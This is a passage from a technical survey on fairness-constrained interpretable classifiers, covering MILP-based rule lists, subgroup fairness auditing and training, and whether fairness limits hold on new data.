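- if x ≥ 6, accept
- otherwise, if x ≤ 3, reject.

Only the applicants with x = 5 and x = 4 remain, both unqualified and both in B. Rejecting them leaves one error, so the prefix passes a test of accuracy alone. Accepting them gives acceptance rates of 0.75 and 0.5, so it also passes a test of fairness alone. But beating the incumbent requires rejecting both, and fairness requires accepting both. The integer program has no solution, and the algorithm discards the prefix without examining its completions. (The example ignores the small penalty that CORELS charges for each rule.)

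The test never discards a useful prefix, because every rule list corresponds to some values of the four variables. It may keep some useless ones because, as Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues point out in *Leveraging MILP to Conciliate Statistical Fairness and Accuracy in Interpretable ML*, the program allows any classification that agrees with the prefix, including ones that no rule list could produce. The program has four variables regardless of how many people are in the data, and each additional group adds two.

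Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on 100 random training sets from COMPAS, with 18 candidate conditions and a 20-minute limit. For demographic parity with tolerances between 0.005 and 0.02, the original algorithm proved optimality in none of the runs, while the version with the integer program did so in all of them. Over a slightly wider range of tolerances, the original algorithm still reached the best known training accuracy in 95% of runs, so on COMPAS the integer program mainly helped to prove optimality. On German credit, with 49 candidate rules and a 40-minute limit, the original algorithm reached the best known accuracy in only 57% of runs, compared with more than 99% with the integer program.

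For larger data, they needed a second improvement. CORELS saves much of its time by comparing prefixes that contain the same conditions in a different order and keeping only the most accurate. Under a fairness constraint this is unsafe, because a less accurate order may be the only one that leads to a fair list. Aïvodji and colleagues instead merge two prefixes only if they also have the same true and false positives and negatives in each group. This is less powerful but preserves the guarantee. On Adult, with 48,842 people, 47 candidate rules and two hours, the share of runs that reached the best known training accuracy at tolerances below 0.02 was:

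| | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|
| Without the integer program | 81.5% | 89.7% |
| With the integer program | 89.2% | 100% |

At these tolerances, no run without merging proved optimality.

The two kinds of rule classifier are hard to compare. Lawless and colleagues found FairCORELS less accurate than their rule sets at every level of fairness, but they could not reproduce its published accuracy with the public code. They suspect the cause was their data preparation, their computer's memory or a difference in the code. FairCORELS is the better choice when a designer needs proof of optimality and a few dozen candidate rules are enough. The proof covers only lists made from those candidates.

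### Unfairness hidden in subgroups

The COMPAS rule set that never flagged a Black woman is an example of fairness gerrymandering, a term used by Kearns, Neel and colleagues in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017). In their example, half the population is Black and half is white, half of each race are women, and a classifier accepts all Black men and all white women, and only them. The acceptance rate is then 50% for men, for women, for Black people and for white people, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man.

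We cannot demand fairness for every possible set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore protect only subgroups that a simple formula can describe using protected attributes. Two kinds of formula are common:

- A conjunction fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, as in "women over 60".
- A linear subgroup contains everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold.

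With p yes-or-no attributes, there are 3^p conjunctions, because a conjunction can require yes, require no, or leave the attribute open for each one. Ten attributes give 59,049 conjunctions, and sixteen give about 43 million.

Small subgroups need special treatment, since a rate computed from five people means little. Kearns and colleagues therefore introduced the size-weighted measure described earlier. For false positive rates, the violation of a subgroup S is

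(share of the population that is in S and has label 0) × |FPR(everyone) − FPR(S)|.

With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup's rate may differ from the overall rate by up to 10 percentage points if its members with label 0 make up 10% of the population. If they make up 1%, the limit allows any difference. The measure thus gives little protection to small minorities, who may need it most, so a designer who cares about a particular small group should add a separate constraint for it.

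### Searching for the most unfair subgroup

Auditing a classifier means finding the subgroup with the largest violation. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) treat this as a classification problem, looking for the conjunction that best separates one set of people from another, such as those a classifier accepts from those it rejects. The better the separation, the more unequal the treatment of that subgroup. They also prove that the number of people needed for a reliable estimate grows only in proportion to the number of protected attributes.

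The search is a MILP. Let uⱼ be 1 if the description includes condition j, and let mᵢ be 1 if person i belongs to the subgroup. Then

- mᵢ ≤ 1 − uⱼ for every condition j that person i fails
- mᵢ ≥ 1 − Σ uⱼ over the conditions that person i fails.

If the description includes any condition that the person fails, the first line forces mᵢ to 0. Otherwise, the second line forces it to 1. Since mᵢ is then automatically 0 or 1, the program needs whole-number variables only for the conditions and one for the direction of the difference. It can also merge people with the same protected attributes. The pricing problem for rule sets has much the same structure. Each problem is to find the single conjunction with the best weighted total over the people who satisfy it, and only the weights differ.

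Linear subgroups are much harder to search than conjunctions. Like linear classifiers, they need a 0/1 variable for each person, or for each distinct combination of attributes. Němeček and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on samples of 50,000 people from five ACS tasks in California, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The solver proved optimality for the conjunctions but not for the linear subgroups. Ten minutes was enough to find the same conjunctions.

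An unfinished search can still prove that a classifier is unfair by finding one subgroup above the limit, which anyone can check by counting. But to certify that a classifier is fair, the search must prove that no subgroup exceeds the limit. In these tests, the solver could therefore certify fairness only for conjunctions.

Conjunctions are also easier to act on. In the ACS travel-time task, the conjunction with the largest discrepancy was white women, while the linear subgroup depended on a weighted sum of 18 features. But a designer must divide age and other numerical attributes into ranges, and the choice of ranges can change which subgroup shows the largest discrepancy. The Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes the conjunction search and a separate test of whether a chosen subgroup's bias stays within a limit.

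### Adding subgroup constraints during training

Each subgroup adds one linear constraint to the training program, but nobody can write down 56 million of them. Němeček and colleagues add them lazily:

1. Start training with no subgroup constraints.
2. When the solver finds a classifier that could become the new incumbent, search for a subgroup whose violation exceeds the limit.
3. If there is one, add its constraint, which excludes this classifier, and continue.
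4. If there is none, accept the classifier as the incumbent.

The solver's lower bound remains valid throughout, because a program with constraints left out is a relaxation. The search in step 2 can stop at the first violating subgroup it finds. Only the last search, which shows that no violation remains, has to be exhaustive.

Very few constraints were necessary. Němeček and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10,000 people from each task and tested them on another 10,000, using five random samples. The limit on the violation for false positive rates was 0.01, or 0.005 for the mobility task, where even an unconstrained classifier met the looser limit. The average numbers of constraints were:

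| ACS task | Protected attributes | Conjunctions in total | Constraints added: conjunctions | Constraints added: linear subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1,229 | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Public coverage | 12 | 56,008,799 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| Mobility | 11 | 11,567,699 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Employment | 11 | 18,381,599 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Travel time | 6 | 47,339 | 5.0 | 10.7 |

No run needed more than 47 constraints. The number needed depends little on the number of subgroups, probably because subgroups overlap. For example, a constraint on Black women also restricts how the classifier can treat Black women over 60.

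Training could run for up to four hours, and each subgroup search for up to five minutes. On the training data, the classifiers met the fairness limit almost exactly, with a modest and sometimes negligible loss of accuracy. On the test data, the violation was usually slightly above the limit, but it was mostly less than 1.5 times the limit and well below the unconstrained classifier's violation. Constraining linear subgroups, which include all the conjunctions, usually kept the violation for conjunctions within the limit even on the test data.

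The guarantees are weaker than the method allows in principle. If a five-minute search runs out of time without finding a violation, that does not prove that none exists. Five minutes was sometimes too short even for conjunctions in the audits of 50,000 people, though the training sets were only a fifth of that size. A designer can address this by running one long audit of the final classifier. Němeček and colleagues also report accuracy, violations and running times for the trained classifiers but no optimality gaps, so we do not know how close the classifiers' accuracy is to the best possible.

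### Comparison with GerryFair

GerryFair, the method of Kearns and colleagues, also adds subgroups as it goes. It extends the game behind the reductions approach. One player trains a classifier, and the other looks for the subgroup it treats most unfairly. The first player's objective then includes a penalty for unfairness to that subgroup. The result is a randomised classifier. Kearns and colleagues prove that a version of the game converges to an approximately optimal answer in a polynomial number of steps if both players have an oracle that solves their problem exactly. Since auditing is hard in general, they use a simpler version of the game in practice and replace the oracle with linear regression, reasoning that such heuristics often work well on real data.

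In audits by Němeček and colleagues, the MILP for linear subgroups consistently found notably larger violations than the GerryFair heuristic. The solver had an advantage because it started from GerryFair's own subgroup or from a logistic regression model, but the result still means that GerryFair had missed worse subgroups. An audit with GerryFair could therefore pass a classifier as fair when a violation exists. On the full datasets, with up to 378,817 people, the MILP usually found larger violations too. It typically came close to its final answer within a few minutes, but took about 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair on the employment task.

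Němeček and colleagues trained GerryFair for up to 2,880 rounds, which should have taken four hours but often took almost twice as long. The MILP classifiers with constraints on linear subgroups often matched or exceeded GerryFair's accuracy and stayed within the limit more reliably. On the public coverage task, GerryFair was less accurate and broke the limit on its own training data, even when the test covered only conjunctions.

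These were linear classifiers trained on data from 10,000 people, whereas GerryFair can use any learning algorithm that accepts weighted costs. For a large model, exact auditing may be more useful than exact training. Němeček and colleagues note that the audit scales much better than training, and that a gradient method could train the classifier while the MILP searches for subgroups to penalise.

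They also tried training rule sets under subgroup constraints. The preliminary results were promising with a single rule, but with three rules the solver sometimes had difficulty finding a good classifier in the time available. They suggest generating the rules by column generation while adding the subgroup constraints lazily. Each new subgroup constraint would then have its own dual value in the pricing problem, as the equalised-odds constraints do in Lawless and colleagues' program.

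## Whether a fair optimum on training data holds on new data

A proof of optimality covers only the training data, but a fairness rule is meant to protect people the classifier has not yet seen. One objection to exact methods is that they find the permitted classifier that best fits the sample, including patterns that arose by chance. For example, the best fair tree of depth two for the eight applicants accepts x = 3 but rejects x = 4, a pattern that rests on two people. A local method that misses this tree might do better on the next eight applicants.

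### Sampling error in a measured gap

Even without any search, a small sample measures fairness poorly. Suppose we fix a classifier in advance, it accepts about 30% of each group, and we measure the gap in acceptance rates on n people from each group. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

√(0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n).

With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.029, so a 95% confidence interval extends 0.057 to either side. Meeting a limit of 0.01 on one sample is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will meet it on the next. A classifier with no true gap would exceed the limit in about 73% of samples this size, and one with a true gap of 0.05 would meet it in about 1 in 15.

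Measuring the gap to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 16,000 people per group. Equal opportunity needs more because it uses only people with label 1. If they make up a fifth of each group and the true positive rate is near 0.3 or 0.7, it takes about 80,000 people per group. Unequal group sizes also make the estimate less precise. Splitting 1,000 people into groups of 900 and 100, rather than two groups of 500, raises the standard error from 0.029 to 0.048.

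The runtime tests of fair decision trees used a tolerance of 0.01 on datasets as small as 118 people. That is a reasonable way to test a solver, but meeting the tolerance on so few people is almost no evidence that a tree will also meet it on future applicants.

### Choosing the classifier on the same data

Training adds a bias, because the constraint favours classifiers whose measured gap happens to be smaller than their true gap. Suppose 20 equally accurate classifiers all have a true gap of 0.05, and their measured gaps vary independently. Each has about a 6.5% chance of meeting a limit of 0.01 on 500 people per group, so there is about a 74% chance that at least one does. If so, the solver will return a classifier that meets the limit, but we should expect its gap in the next sample to be about 0.05.

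Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how bad this can get. For any list of N classifiers fixed in advance, we can be 95% confident that every measured gap is within

√(ln(40N)/n)

of the true one, with n people in each group. For n = 500, this margin is 0.09 for a single classifier, 0.19 for a million, and 0.28 for the 1.7 × 10¹⁵ scoring systems that use five of 77 features. With 16,000 people per group, the last figure falls to 0.05. These are worst-case margins, and the usual error is smaller because similar classifiers make similar decisions.

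The margin depends on how many classifiers a method could return, so it is the same for an exact solver and a local method that search the same class. But the exact solver searches that class more thoroughly, and only experiments can show whether this makes it overfit more.

### Optimal and greedy trees on test data

The best evidence comes from decision trees without fairness constraints. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, compared optimal trees from STreeD with greedy trees from CART on 109 public datasets of 250 to 100,000 cases. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They chose the complexity of each method's tree by cross-validation within the training data.

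At the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on test data, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times larger.

They also generated data from known trees and added noise to the features or flipped up to half of the labels. The optimal trees were consistently more accurate than CART, with or without a depth limit. But when tree size was not tuned, optimal trees of depth three did worse than CART trees of the same depth on small samples from three large datasets. Tuning reversed this result, and van der Linden and colleagues attribute earlier reports of overfitting to comparisons without tuning.

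Some of these researchers also developed STreeD, but later work has similar findings. *Optimal hypersurface decision trees* (2025), which uses trees with more flexible splits, found that optimal solutions were robust to scarce and noisy data. *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025) used MILPs to build trees with a linear model in each leaf. These trees were about as accurate as those from other methods and consistently smaller, although some searches ran out of time before proving optimality.

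This may not extend to fairness. An optimal tree starts with higher training accuracy than a heuristic one, so it can lose more accuracy on new data and still be more accurate. It has no such advantage in fairness, because the exact method and the heuristic may both stop right at the fairness limit. If they do, any increase in the fairness gap on new data violates the limit.

### Fairness constraints on test data

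*Improving fairness generalization through a sample-robust optimization method* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) measured this increase for FairCORELS, the branch-and-bound algorithm for rule lists, with a cap on the size of its search. With demographic parity required at ε = 0.01, the average gap over five splits rose from 0.009 in training to 0.034 in testing on COMPAS, from 0.009 to 0.013 on Adult, and from 0.010 to 0.014 on the Default credit-card data. It did not change on Bank Marketing, a dataset about which customers open a term deposit.

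Part of the increase on COMPAS is probably sampling error, because the test sets held just over 1,000 people. With 500 people per group and an acceptance rate of 30%, even a perfectly fair classifier would have an average absolute gap of about 0.023.

Methods without an optimality guarantee have the same problem. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS with and without fairness penalties. In every case, unfairness was higher on test data than on training data, most clearly when there were few training examples. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

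The experiments of Ferry and colleagues allow a rough comparison of exact search with gradient training. On COMPAS, FairCORELS exceeded its unfairness limit by an average of 0.024 on test data, while neural networks trained by two gradient methods exceeded theirs by 0.019 and 0.025. This is weak evidence because the fairness criteria and test sets differed, but it does not suggest that exact search overfits fairness more than gradient training does.

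The amount of data behind each constraint seems to matter more than the type of solver. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) describes a task with 16 constraints for different regions, some with very little data. Violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. On the paper's larger datasets, training and test results were much more similar. The subgroup constraints described earlier, with 10,000 training cases, also generalized fairly well to new data.

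### A stricter limit or a validation set

The simplest remedy is to train with a stricter limit on the gap than the one we want to meet. To be 95% confident that a fixed classifier's true gap is below 0.05, we need a measured gap of at most 0.002 with 500 people per group, or 0.026 with 2,000. The margin must be larger if we choose the classifier using the same data we use to measure its gap. With small groups, the required limit can fall below zero, so even a measured gap of zero would not be enough.

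A stricter fairness limit does not make a MILP larger, but it lowers accuracy and may not reduce unfairness enough on new data. Ferry and colleagues trained FairCORELS with 147 different limits. The tightest limits produced small fairness gaps in training but considerably larger ones in testing, and no limit brought the test gap as low as the lowest achieved by their more robust version of the algorithm.

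Another remedy is to check fairness on people whose data was not used to fit the model. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) use one half of the training data to fit the model's coefficients and the other half to set the penalties for violating the constraints. They prove that the sampling error in the constraints then depends on the number of constraints and the size of the second half, but not on the model's complexity.

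A designer with an exact solver can do something similar by training a classifier at each of ten limits and choosing among them on a validation set. The choice is then among ten classifiers instead of 1.7 × 10¹⁵, and with 500 new people per group the worst-case margin falls from 0.28 to 0.11. An unbiased estimate of the chosen classifier's gap requires a third sample, because the validation set was used to choose it.

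Splitting the data leaves less of it for fitting the model. In experiments by Cotter and colleagues, splitting reduced a neural network's average constraint violation on COMPAS test data from 0.038 to 0.004, but raised the error rate from 35.3% to 37.8%. On a task of matching business listings, with 18 groups that each needed their own minimum recall, splitting barely changed the violation.

### Constraints that must hold on perturbed samples

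Ferry and colleagues instead require the fairness limit to hold even if some people had been missing from the training data. They define a classifier's sample-robustness as the smallest share of people whose removal would make the classifier violate the limit.

For the eight applicants, demographic parity at ε = 0.25 allows a gap of at most 0.25 between the groups' acceptance rates. The depth-two tree with one error accepts three of four people in A and two of four in B, so its gap is exactly 0.25. Removing the rejected applicant from A raises that group's rate to 1 and the gap to 0.5, so the tree's robustness is 1/8. The top-six rule accepts three of four in both groups, and no single removal raises its gap above 0.25. Removing one rejected person from A and one accepted person from B raises it to 1/3, so the rule's robustness is 2/8. Requiring the limit to hold after any single removal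 rules out the tree. Every other fair classifier with one error also has a gap of exactly 0.25 and can exceed the limit after one removal, so the requirement adds one error.

We can calculate a given classifier's robustness by solving a small integer program with four variables, which count the accepted and rejected people to remove from each group. The program contains ratios of these variables, but a solver takes only a fraction of a second. It uses only the classifier's decisions, so we can use it to audit any model.

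We cannot require the limit to survive every possible removal, because under demographic parity only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer would pass. Ferry and colleagues therefore train repeatedly, each time requiring more robustness than the last classifier had. One version stops when the gap on a validation set is within the limit. The most robust version continues until just before the classifier becomes constant. For FairCORELS with ε = 0.01, the test results were:

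| Dataset | Gap: ordinary | Gap: validation stop | Gap: most robust | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: validation stop | Accuracy: most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 78.2% | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| COMPAS | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 56.9% | 54.2% | 53.2% |
| Default | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 80.1% | 79.8% | 78.1% |
| Bank Marketing | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.1% |

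Using the validation set to decide when to stop roughly halved the gap on Adult and COMPAS but lowered accuracy by one to three points. The most robust classifiers met the limit on every dataset, but on Adult and Default they were about as accurate as a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction.

Repeated training is slow, so Ferry and colleagues also offer a heuristic that draws random subsets of the training data and requires the fairness limit to hold on each one. If each person has a 50% chance of being in a subset, the gap in that subset typically differs from the gap in the full sample by about one standard error, which is about as much variation as sampling error creates. In a MILP, each subset would add only two linear inequalities for demographic parity between two groups. In FairCORELS, the heuristic added no significant computing time.

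They also compared the random subsets with the validation method of Cotter and colleagues on neural networks. In this table of test results, a violation of zero or less means that the classifier met the constraint:

| Dataset | Error: ordinary | Error: validation | Error: 50 subsets | Violation: ordinary | Violation: validation | Violation: 50 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.006 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
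| COMPAS | 32.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 0.025 | 0.001 | −0.012 |
| Default | 19.3% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 0.030 | 0.011 | −0.005 |
| Bank Marketing | 9.9% | 10.5% | 11.7% | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

With the better of two training algorithms, the random subsets reduced violations more than the validation set did on all four datasets, and on COMPAS they also reduced the error. With the other algorithm, 50 subsets left the violation on Default unchanged at 0.035, while the validation set reduced it to 0.012. For an exact solver, random subsets look like a good first choice because they are easy to add and leave all the data available for training, but a designer should still measure the result on new data.

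### Changes in the population

The tests of fairness constraints described so far use training and test data from the same dataset. Once a classifier is in use, the mix of applicants may change, and a larger training sample does not prevent the problems this causes. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone with a high grade, and 40% of each group have one. If the share in group B later falls to 30%, the gap in acceptance rates becomes 0.10 even though the classifier has not changed.

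Sample-robust constraints offer some protection, because removing people changes the makeup of the sample. With 500 people in each group, removing 72 of the 200 accepted people in B brings its acceptance rate just below 30%. A limit of 0.10 that still holds after any 72 people (7.2% of the sample) are removed would cover this change. It could not cover new people unlike anyone in the training data.

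*Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data* (2020) takes a related approach and enforces fairness for a set of ways to reweight the training cases. On ordinary test data, its classifiers were mostly about as fair as those of other methods and somewhat less accurate, so the added protection is useful only if the population changes. Grari and colleagues (2024), in *On the Fairness ROAD*, train a model against an adversary that is trained to infer the protected attribute from the predictions, and give more weight to cases where this inference is easy. They report better fairness under a changed distribution. Neither method comes with a proof that its classifier is the most accurate one that would remain fair.

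Another option is to predict when a change in the data will make a classifier break the fairness limit. Ferry and colleagues describe Fairness Warnings, which shifts the averages of the features in the training data, records which shifts break the limit, and trains a simple model to recognise them.

A designer can also keep measuring the gap after deployment. With 500 new decisions per group, a gap of 0.10 is more than three standard errors from zero, so it would soon be noticeable. A gap of 0.02 is less than one standard error from zero, and detecting it reliably would take thousands of decisions per group.
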